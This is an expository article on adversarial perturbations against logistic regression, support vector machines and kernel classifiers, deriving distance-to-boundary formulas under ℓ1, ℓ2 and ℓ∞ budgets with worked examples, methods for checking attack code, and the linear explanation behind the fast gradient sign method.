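# Logistic regression, support vector machines and kernel methods under adversarial perturbation

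## The three models and the attacker's budget

Logistic regression and the support vector machine are standard methods for sorting inputs into two classes. Both learn from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or legitimate. Kernel methods extend them to classes that no flat boundary can separate. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong. Research on these perturbations began with spam and malware filters and later moved to deep neural networks, the many-layered models that now dominate image and language processing. The older classifiers remain useful in this research because they are simple enough to allow exact answers, while deep networks usually allow only estimates.

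### The linear score

A computer stores an input as a list of d numbers, the vector x. For an email these might be word counts; for a small grey image, the brightness of each pixel. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

This number is the score f(x), and its sign gives the predicted class. Points with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. An attacker tries to push that product below zero.

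Logistic regression converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95. Training then looks for the weights under which the labels in the training set are most probable, a problem that Fu and Narasimhan, in *Logistic Regression*, write out for labels 0 and 1. With labels ±1 the formula is shorter. The model gives the correct label the probability σ(y·f(x)), and maximising the product of these probabilities over the training set is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms. Each term of that sum is the logistic loss:

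log(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

If one hyperplane separates the two classes, infinitely many do. The support vector machine, as Cortes and Vapnik (1995) describe it in *Support-Vector Networks*, uses the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. They fix the scale of w by requiring y·f(x) ≥ 1 at every training point. The margin then equals 1 divided by the length of w, so maximizing the margin means finding the shortest w that meets the requirement. The training points where y·f(x) is exactly 1 are the support vectors. They alone determine the hyperplane, so deleting the other training points and fitting the model again gives the same result.

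Real classes usually overlap, and then no hyperplane meets the requirement. One might ask for the hyperplane with the fewest training errors, but Cortes and Vapnik point out that this problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves it efficiently for large data sets. Their soft margin instead lets each point fall short of 1 by some amount and keeps the total shortfall small. The shortfall of a point is its hinge loss:

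max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Modern soft-margin training usually minimises the sum of the hinge losses plus a weight penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the losses. The support vectors now include points inside the margin and misclassified points. Practitioners add the same penalty to logistic regression, where it also stops the weights from growing without limit on separable data. Once w and b separate the data, doubling them shrinks every logistic loss without moving the boundary, so without a penalty the weights have no best value and grow for as long as training runs.

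The two losses are close for a misclassified point and differ in kind for a point that the model already classifies well.

| y·f(x) | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.007 |

At y·f(x) = 3, the hinge loss and its slope are both zero, so moving the point slightly does not change the fitted support vector machine. The logistic loss there is 0.049, with a slope of about −0.047, so the point still has a small effect on the logistic regression weights, and every other training point affects them too.

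Neither loss measures how far a point lies from the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten raises a score of 3 to 30 but doesn't change how far an attacker must move the point to cross the boundary. That distance depends on the score relative to the size of the weights, which is one reason the weight penalty matters for robustness as well as for ordinary accuracy.

### Kernels

Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin and the other surrounds it. No line separates them in the original coordinates, but one does in the coordinates x₁² and x₂², where the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 becomes a line. Cortes and Vapnik's support vector machine uses this idea. A fixed function φ maps each input x to a vector φ(x) in a feature space, usually of much higher dimension, and a hyperplane separates the classes there.

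The cost of the map looks prohibitive. For polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 input dimensions, Cortes and Vapnik put the feature space at a billion dimensions. The kernel trick, which they credit to work by Boser, Guyon and Vapnik in 1992, avoids the map altogether, and a two-dimensional case is enough to see how. Take the quadratic kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)² and expand it:

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

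The right-hand side is the dot product of two three-dimensional vectors, φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and φ(z) = (z₁², √2·z₁z₂, z₂²). With x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the dot product x·z is 5 and its square is 25. Computing the three-dimensional vectors first gives φ(x) = (1, 2√2, 4) and φ(z) = (9, 3√2, 1), whose dot product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. In 200 dimensions with a higher power, raising x·z to that power still takes only one dot product and one power.

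A kernel is any similarity function k(x, z) that equals such a dot product. If k is symmetric and positive definite, a suitable feature space exists, by a theorem of Aronszajn that *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) restates, and we don't need to write φ down. *Large-scale Kernel Methods and Applications to Lifelong Robot Learning* (2019) explains that the fitted linear model depends on its inputs only through dot products, so replacing each dot product with a kernel makes the linear method nonlinear.

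Training produces a weight vector in feature space that is a weighted sum of the transformed training points, so the score of a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points x₁, …, x_n:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + α_n k(x, x_n) + b

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses this form without the constant b and fits the coefficients α with several losses. The hinge loss gives a kernel support vector machine, in which only support vectors have nonzero coefficients. The logistic loss gives kernel logistic regression, and the squared error gives kernel ridge regression.

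In all of these kernel methods, the function norm ‖f‖ plays the role that the length of w plays in a linear model. It is the length of the weight vector in feature space, and the kernel again lets us compute it without φ. Leaving b aside, ‖f‖² is the sum of α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of training points. Penalizing ‖f‖² is the kernel version of the weight penalty. The norm also limits how fast the score can change as an input moves.

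Two kernels recur throughout the literature on robustness. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)). The Laplacian kernel in Yadav and colleagues' experiments is exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which uses the Euclidean distance instead of its square. *Data Depth as a Risk* defines the Laplacian kernel with the sum of absolute differences as its distance. The length scale σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, two points 0.1 apart have a Gaussian similarity of 0.995 and a Laplacian similarity of 0.905, so the Laplacian kernel falls faster near a training point. At a distance of 3, the Gaussian similarity is the lower of the two, 0.011 against 0.050. Shrinking σ to 0.1 lowers the Gaussian similarity at distance 0.1 to 0.61, so each training point affects predictions only in its immediate surroundings.

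A boundary in a high-dimensional feature space can overfit, meaning it fits the training points but fails on new ones. For separable data, Cortes and Vapnik show that the expected error rate on new inputs is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points, whatever the dimension. In their experiments that ratio fell as low as 0.03. This bound covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, so it gives no guarantee once an attacker alters them.

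A kernel classifier's score is linear in φ(x) and in the coefficients α, but an attacker changes x, and the score is generally nonlinear in x. As a function of x, it is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each training point.

### Perturbations, budgets and robust accuracy

An attacker at test time targets a trained model by replacing an input x with x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. The budget ε caps the size of δ. Without a cap, the attacker could replace a picture of a pig with a picture of an airliner, and the changed classification would be correct. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) lists corruption of the training data separately as data poisoning, which is not covered here.

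A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of its absolute entries. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4. Turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation of size 1 in all three norms. The overall shift is therefore within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 but exceeds an ℓ2 budget of 1, and the reverse is true of the single-pixel change. Image budgets are often written as fractions of 255, the number of brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm lets every pixel change by up to eight steps.

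Norms are a convenient but rough measure of whether a perturbation is small enough to escape notice. A slight rotation of a picture changes many pixels by a lot but looks harmless to a person. For data about people or bank accounts, a perturbed record must also still be a possible record, and Yadav and colleagues use an attack that respects such constraints. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget.

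Most experiments report robust accuracy, the share of test points that stay correctly classified under every perturbation within the budget. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and a larger budget cannot raise it, because it still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. A point that the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure, since δ = 0 is always within budget.

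A failed attack doesn't show that a point withstands every perturbation, because it may have missed one that would succeed and prove the point vulnerable. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and careful experimenters run several attacks. Yadav and colleagues ran two white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters and gradients, and reported the lower of the two accuracies.

### A minimum over a maximum

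Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training points as they stand. Nothing in that objective refers to an attacker, and the 2018 notes argue that vulnerability to one should therefore surprise nobody. Adversarial training puts the attacker into the objective. It replaces the loss at each point with the worst loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause:

minimise over f: the average over i of [ maximum over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of loss(y_i, f(x_i + δ_i)) ]

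Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this min-max form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to describe attack and defence in one formula. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by training the model to withstand the attack. The formula also gives a criterion for success, because if the inner maximum is small enough at a point, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction there.

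For a neural network, the inner maximum is hard to find because the loss as a function of δ can have many separate peaks. The online tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* groups the available methods by the result they give. Gradient-based search climbs to a peak, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss. Convex relaxation solves an easier problem and gives an upper bound. Exact combinatorial optimisation finds the true value. Mądry, Makelov and their co-authors ran gradient search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and reached peaks of nearly equal height. This is good evidence that the search works well on those networks, though they grant that it could have missed an isolated higher peak.

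For a linear model, the worst-case perturbation can be computed directly. A perturbation δ changes the score y·f(x) by y·(w·δ), and under an ℓ∞ budget of ε the attacker can choose each entry of δ separately. The most damaging choice moves each entry j by ε against the sign of y·w_j. This lowers the score by ε|w_j| per entry, or ε‖w‖₁ in total. For example, take w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 1) and y = +1, which give a score of 1. A budget of 0.2 lowers the score by 0.6 and the prediction does not change, but a budget of 0.4 lowers it by 1.2 and the prediction flips.

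For other norms, only the measure of w changes. The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest dot product that w can have with a perturbation of size one. It is the ℓ1 norm when the budget is in ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 norm when the budget is in ℓ2. The hinge and logistic losses never fall when y·f(x) falls, so the perturbation that lowers y·f(x) most also maximizes the loss. The inner maximum is therefore the ordinary loss at y·f(x) − ε‖w‖*. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, start from this formula and note that the outer problem remains convex, so every local minimum is a global one.

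Linear models are good for testing attacks because a formula gives the most damage an attack can do. Someone who writes a new attack can test it on a logistic regression, and if more points stay correctly classified than the formula allows, the attack is at fault. Theorists also use this property, and Ribeiro and colleagues cite studies that used linear models to work out how robustness trades off against accuracy and how it changes when a model has more parameters than data, with the eventual aim of understanding deep networks. Linear models are also useful in their own right, for example in genetics, where measurements per individual far outnumber the individuals and analysts prefer simple, heavily penalised models.

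Kernel classifiers fall between linear models and deep networks. Training them is a convex problem, as it is for linear models, but Yadav and colleagues note that the attacker's problem is in general not convex once the score is nonlinear in x, so bounds and search replace the exact formula available for linear models. They also cite results that kernel machines approximate neural networks in certain regimes, which have renewed interest in how kernel machines behave under attack.

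## The smallest change that crosses a flat boundary

For a linear classifier, the smallest budget that flips a prediction is the distance from the input to the boundary. It follows from the most that a given budget can lower the score, and a short derivation gives it exactly in any of the usual norms.

### The distance formula

Suppose the score f(x) = w·x + b is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so reaching the boundary takes a δ with w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a δ of a given size can achieve:

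|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖δ‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute values of δ's entries. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. The norm of w on the right-hand side is the dual norm, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε gives the bound ε‖w‖₁. For an ℓ1 budget, each product |w_j||δ_j| is at most ‖w‖_∞·|δ_j|, and summing over j gives the bound ‖w‖_∞·‖δ‖₁. For ℓ2, the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

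A perturbation of size ε therefore lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖*. It cannot bring the score to zero unless ε‖w‖* is at least |f(x)|, so the distance to the boundary is at least

|f(x)| / ‖w‖*

The distance equals this value because in every norm some perturbation turns the inequality into an equality. For a positive score, the perturbations are as follows (a negative score reverses the signs):

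- Under ℓ∞, every feature moves by the same amount, f(x)/‖w‖₁, against the sign of its weight.
- Under ℓ2, the point moves by −f(x)·w/‖w‖₂², a step along w that meets the boundary at a right angle.
- Under ℓ1, only the feature with the largest absolute weight moves, by f(x)/‖w‖_∞ against the sign of that weight.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, reach the same result by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. In three dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, and the first contact includes a corner, where all coordinates have changed equally. The ℓ1 ball is an octahedron with its tips on the coordinate axes, and the first contact includes a tip, where only one coordinate has changed. Other norms give shapes in between. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) restates a formula by Melachrinoudis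 for every p ≥ 1, in which feature j moves in proportion to |w_j|^(q−1). With q = 1 all features move equally, with q = 2 they move in proportion to their weights, and as q grows the change concentrates on the feature with the largest |w_j|.

The formula is older than the research on adversarial perturbations. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used it to look for the plane that minimises the summed distances of the misclassified points. Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, believe this was its first explicit use in linear classification, though others had derived it in different settings. Finding Mangasarian's best plane is much harder than measuring the distance to a given plane, which takes one division. For 100,000 points in ten dimensions under the ℓ∞ norm, Audet and his co-authors needed about 84 hours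 of processor time.

The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size |f(x)|/‖w‖* and gives the point a score of zero. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) counts a score of zero as a flipped label, and so do the calculations below. An attacker who wants a strictly wrong answer has to go slightly further, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack designed for neural networks, lengthens its final perturbation by 2 per cent.

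Rescaling w and b together leaves the distance unchanged, so we can scale them to make the dual norm of w equal 1. The absolute score is then the distance. The direction of the best perturbation depends only on w and on which side of the boundary x lies. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, point out that a direction that works against one input of a linear classifier therefore works against every other input with the same label, though the required length differs.

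### A worked example

For w = (3, −4), b = 0 and x = (2, 0.25), with true label +1, the score is 3·2 − 4·0.25 = 5. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of w are 7, 5 and 4, so the distance to the boundary is 5/7 ≈ 0.714 under ℓ∞, 1 under ℓ2 and 5/4 under ℓ1.

| Norm of the budget | Smallest perturbation | Perturbed point | Its ℓ∞ size | Its ℓ2 size | Its ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−5/7, 5/7) | (9/7, 27/28) | 0.714 | 1.010 | 1.429 |
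| ℓ2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 1.05) | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 1.25) | (2, 1.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Substituting the perturbed points into the score confirms that each lies on the boundary:

- ℓ∞: 3·(9/7) − 4·(27/28) = 27/7 − 27/7 = 0
- ℓ2: 3·1.4 − 4·1.05 = 4.2 − 4.2 = 0
- ℓ1: 3·2 − 4·1.5 = 6 − 6 = 0

In each of the three size columns, the smallest entry belongs to the perturbation built for that norm.

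A budget of 1 has a different effect in each norm. Under ℓ∞ the attacker can use δ = (−1, 1), which moves the point to (1, 1.25), where the score is 3 − 5 = −2. A logistic regression with these weights gives the correct label a probability of 0.993 before the change and 0.119 after it. Under ℓ2 the same budget is just enough to reach the boundary, where the probability is 0.5. Under ℓ1 it lowers the score only to 1, so the prediction is still correct and the correct label has a probability of 0.731.

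### Several classes

With more than two classes, a linear model has a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and it predicts the class with the highest score f_k(x). Softmax regression, the multiclass form of logistic regression, works this way. An input in class c changes class when another score catches up with f_c. The difference f_c − f_k is itself a linear score with the weight vector w_c − w_k, so the two-class formula applies to each rival class, and the distance is the smallest of the results:

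min over k ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_c − w_k‖*

As Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors describe, the inputs that the model assigns to class c fill a polyhedron, and the smallest perturbation that changes the class moves the input to the nearest face.

The nearest face need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For the same x = (2, 0.25), three classes with w₁ = (3, 0), w₂ = (2.4, −0.8), w₃ = (0, 4) and no constants have scores of 6, 4.6 and 1. Class 2 is 1.4 behind class 1, and w₁ − w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so its boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.4. Class 3 is 5 behind, but w₁ − w₃ = (3, −4) has length 5, so its boundary is at a distance of 1. An attack that tried only class 2 would overstate the smallest distance by 40 per cent.

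Bounding the effect on each class separately, instead of taking the norm of the difference, would mean dividing by ‖w₁‖ + ‖w₃‖ = 7, which guarantees a distance of only 5/7 for class 3. That guarantee is valid but too cautious, because it assumes that one perturbation can have the worst possible effect on both scores at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes the same point about softmax regression, where a single perturbation usually can't line up with the weight vectors of all classes. The separate norms can also be made arbitrarily large by adding the same vector to every w_k, which changes no prediction and no difference between weight vectors. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove a lower bound on the distance for any smoothly differentiable classifier, using differences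 of gradients in place of differences of weights, and show that linear classifiers attain it.

An attacker may want the classifier to choose one particular wrong class, l. Charles and his co-authors note that a perturbation that raises the score of class l above that of the original class may raise a third class's score even higher. The distance to the boundary between the original class and class l is therefore only a lower bound on the size of the perturbation a targeted attack needs.

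### Inputs with a limited range

Many inputs have a fixed range. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1, a black pixel cannot become darker. This restricts the attacker's perturbations, so the distance to the boundary is at least |f(x)|/‖w‖* and may be larger. The formula remains exact if a perturbation of that size can reach the boundary while keeping the input in range.

With w = (3, −4) as before, b = 2, x = (0.1, 0.2) and both features confined to [0, 1], the score is 0.3 − 0.8 + 2 = 1.5. The plain formula gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1.5/7 ≈ 0.214, but that perturbation would push the first feature to −0.114. The first feature can fall by only 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.3, so the second must rise by 0.3 to remove the remaining 1.2. The score is then zero at (0, 0.5), and the true ℓ∞ distance is 0.3, 40 per cent more than the plain formula gives. The same point is the nearest one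 under ℓ2, at a distance of 0.316, compared with 0.3 from the plain formula. Under ℓ1 the plain formula is exact here, because the smallest change moves only the second feature, from 0.2 to 0.575, which is within the allowed range.

Hein and Andriushchenko give exact algorithms for the three norms, and each takes about as long as sorting the d features. They work as follows:

- Under ℓ∞, each feature moves by a common amount t or to the end of its range, whichever comes first. The algorithm finds the t at which the score reaches zero. Sorting the features by the room they have left shows where each one stops contributing.
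- Under ℓ2, feature j moves by λ|w_j| or to the end of its range, and the algorithm solves for λ.
- Under ℓ1, the feature with the largest absolute weight moves to the end of its range, then the next largest, until the score reaches zero. The last feature usually stops partway.

Sometimes every feature reaches the end of its range while the score is still positive. With b = 4.5 in the example, the lowest score in the range is 0.5, at the corner (0, 1), so no perturbation within the range flips the prediction. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use the exact calculation inside an attack on neural networks. In such a case, their procedure returns the corner nearest the boundary.

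Many attacks take the shortcut of computing the plain perturbation and then clipping it, which resets any value outside the range to the nearest allowed one. In the example with b = 2, clipping the plain ℓ∞ perturbation gives the point (0, 0.414), where the score is still 0.34, so the clipped perturbation does not cross the boundary.

Clipping does no harm when the attacker has a fixed ℓ∞ budget. The budget and the range each confine every feature to an interval, and the intersection is also an interval, so the features can still move independently. With a budget of 0.3, clipping gives exactly the point (0, 0.5). An ℓ2 budget ties the features together, because when one feature reaches the edge of its range, the unused budget can go to another. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.32, stepping along w and then clipping gives (0, 0.456), which has a score of 0.18, although (0, 0.503) is also within the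 budget and has a negative score.

The same difference affects attacks that take many steps and return to the permitted region after each one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that enforcing the budget and the range one after the other finds the nearest permitted point under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, the result is always permitted but not necessarily the nearest such point. *Mind the box* (2021) gives an exact algorithm for an ℓ1 budget combined with the range [0, 1].

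### Exact robust accuracy at every budget

The test points' distances to the boundary determine robust accuracy at every budget ε. It is the share of test points whose distance exceeds ε, counting misclassified points as having distance zero.

Suppose a classifier gets nine of ten test points right, and their ℓ∞ distances, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.21, 0.30 and 0.42. Counting the distances above each budget gives the curve:

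| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The calculation needs one score per test point and one norm for the whole classifier. It uses only w and b from the classifier, so a logistic regression and a support vector machine with the same hyperplane have the same curve, regardless of training loss. With two classes and no limits on the inputs, changing the norm only changes the constant that divides the scores, so the ℓ2 curve is the ℓ∞ curve stretched horizontally by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This relation need not hold with more than two classes, because the nearest boundary can depend on the norm, or with a limited input range, because the room available for a perturbation can also depend on it.

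Croce and Hein point out that, for neural networks, an attack with a fixed budget has to run again for every ε, while one that searches for the smallest perturbation covers all budgets in one run. For a linear model, the sorted distances to the boundary also cover all budgets, and they give the exact value instead of an upper bound.

The area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε is the average distance to the boundary, counting misclassified points as zero. In the example it is 0.139. If the model classifies all the training data correctly, the curve for that data first drops when ε reaches the margin. Fawzi and his co-authors measure robustness by the average distance and contrast it with the margin of a support vector machine. Either number can mislead on its own. For example, if all ten points were at a distance of 0.139, the average would be the same, but robust accuracy at ε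 = 0.1 would be 100 per cent instead of 50.

In an example from the same paper, the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget has a single step. The images are 5 by 5 pixels and show a vertical line in one class and a horizontal line in the other. Each pixel also gets a small extra brightness, say +0.01 in the first class and −0.01 in the second. A linear classifier that sums the pixels, divides by 5 and subtracts 1 gives every image a score of +0.05 or −0.05 and makes no mistakes. Its weights are all 0.2, so ‖w‖₁ = 5 and every image lies at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 from the boundary. Robust accuracy is therefore 100 per cent for budgets below 0.01 and zero from 0.01 on, which cannot be inferred from ordinary accuracy. A person would still see the lines clearly after a change of 0.01.

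### Testing an attack against the known answer

Testers can use these formulas to check attack code on a linear model against the optimum at each point. An attack with a fixed budget should lower each y·f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖*. An attack that seeks the smallest perturbation should return one of size |f(x)|/‖w‖*, apart from rounding and any deliberate overshoot. A result weaker than the optimum means the search is faulty, and a stronger one means the code has exceeded its budget or measured it in the wrong norm. If inputs have a limited range, the tester needs the exact distance within that range, because the plain formula would make a correct attack look too weak.

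*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that its fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss, is exact for logistic regression, so code for this method should match the ℓ∞ optimum to within rounding error.

Comparing an attack's final score with the optimum reveals errors that don't show up in accuracy. In the first example, the score is 5, the ℓ∞ budget is 1, and the optimum is −2. An attack that wrongly steps along w, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, uses δ = (−0.75, 1) and reaches −1.25. The prediction still flips, so accuracy is unaffected, but the score is 0.75 above the optimum. An attack that takes ten steps of 0.05 per feature uses only half the budget and stops at a score of 1.5, so the point is wrongly counted as robust.

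A third fault appears when the tester rescales the model. Multiplying w and b by 200 leaves every distance unchanged but raises the score in the example to 1,000. The slope of the logistic loss there is about e^(−1000), which rounds to zero in double precision, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the input unchanged. This is gradient masking, meaning that the model looks robust only because the attack can't rely on its gradients. Croce and Hein describe the same weakness in attacks on networks that use the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass version of the logistic loss. They prove that rescaling the classifier does not change the output of their own attack, which uses ratios of scores to gradients.

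A large neural network has no such reference value, so testers usually have to compare attacks with each other. On one small network for handwritten digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors found an average perturbation of 0.2 times the length of the image with their own attack and 1.0 times with the fast gradient sign method. The larger figure therefore overstates the distance to the boundary, and the smaller one could too. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because they measured both attacks in ℓ2, while the sign method suits an ℓ∞ budget and used one ε for all images.

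A sound attack must pass the test on a linear model, but an attack that passes may still fail on a curved boundary. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the test cannot detect a search that fails when the gradient changes as the input moves.

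## Why tiny changes to many features are enough

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁, a sum with one term per feature. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this sum to explain why small perturbations fool image classifiers. They proposed that deep networks behave too much like linear models, which are easy to fool when they have many inputs. A year earlier, Szegedy and other colleagues had reported that deep networks misclassify images after changes too small to see. Researchers first guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity, and that adversarial examples were rare points scattered through the input space, like rational numbers among the reals.

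### The linear explanation

If m is the average absolute weight of the d features, then ‖w‖₁ = md, and the worst perturbation changes the score by

εmd

The budget ε limits the change to each feature separately and does not depend on the number of features d, while the change in the score grows in proportion to d. With ε = 0.01 and an average absolute weight of m = 0.1, each feature contributes 0.001 on average. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, and their contributions add up to 0.784. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and the total is about 150.

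Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A logistic regression has ten features and weights of +1 or −1. For one input, whose features range from −4 to 5, its score is −3, so it gives class 1 a probability of 5 per cent. Moving a feature by 0.5 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.5 to the score. Doing this to all ten features raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88 per cent.

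An ordinary 8-bit image file discards any brightness difference smaller than 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that, if the classes are well separated, a classifier should therefore give an image the same label after a perturbation δ whose every entry is below that threshold. But a linear model adds w·δ to its score whatever else the image contains. They call this "accidental steganography", meaning that the model responds to the faint pattern that matches its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

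### Worst-case perturbations and random noise

Random noise of the same size does far less damage. Suppose each entry of δ is +ε or −ε with equal probability, independently of the others. Each term w_jδ_j then has mean zero and variance ε²w_j². The variances add, so the change in the score has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂. The worst case is larger than this typical effect by a factor of

‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

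The ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and it reaches its maximum of √d if all weights have the same absolute value. This maximum is 28 for 784 pixels and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

In Karpathy's example the ratio is only 3.2, and 56 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns raise the score from −3 to zero or above. With 784 equal weights and a budget just large enough for the worst perturbation to reach the boundary, exactly one of the 2^784 sign patterns reaches it. Even with ten times that budget, random signs cross the boundary only about once in 400 attempts.

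Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for the ℓ2 norm. They add noise of a fixed length in a random direction and find the greatest length at which at most a small share of directions, 1 per cent in their experiments, change the label. For a linear classifier, that length exceeds the distance to the boundary by a factor proportional to √d. In high dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along w is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so it exceeds 2.33/√d with a probability of about 1 per cent. The factor is therefore about √d/2.33, which is 12 for 784 pixels and 24 for the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image.

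Their measurements on linear support vector machines fit this estimate closely. For images of the digits 4 and 5, scaled to length 1, the average distance to the boundary was 0.08 and the tolerable noise length was 0.97, about 12 times as long. For photographs of airplanes and automobiles, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94, a factor of about 24. Noise nearly as long as the image rarely changed the answer, so a noise test would have made these classifiers seem far more robust than they were.

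### The fast gradient sign method

For a nonlinear model, no single weight vector gives the direction of attack. Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient of the loss instead, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each input feature:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(y, f(x)))

This is the fast gradient sign method. For logistic regression, the gradient is −y·σ(−y·f(x))·w. The factor σ(−y·f(x)) is always positive, so the sign of the gradient is −y·sign(w), which is the exact worst-case direction. For a network, the method treats the loss as linear over the whole perturbation budget. It needs only one gradient per image, which can be computed quickly with backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The earlier attack by Szegedy and his colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for every image.

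The attack can be expected to work on neural networks because designers favour units that behave almost linearly, which make networks easier to train. Each unit in a maxout network, for example, outputs the largest of several linear functions. The 2014 experiments included both linear models and neural networks, and used two datasets: MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

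| Model | Task | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3 or 7 | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax regression | MNIST, ten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, ten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Before the attack, the logistic regression misclassified 1.6 per cent of the 3s and 7s. Its 99 per cent error rate under attack is the exact worst case for that budget if pixels may leave the range from 0 to 1. The figures for the other models are lower bounds on the worst case.

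A budget of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, far above the precision of the image format. The paper defends it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the perturbed digits. That is reasonable, but it means the MNIST results concern visible changes. The evidence for the argument about precision is instead a single picture for which a perturbation with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step of an 8-bit image, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs.

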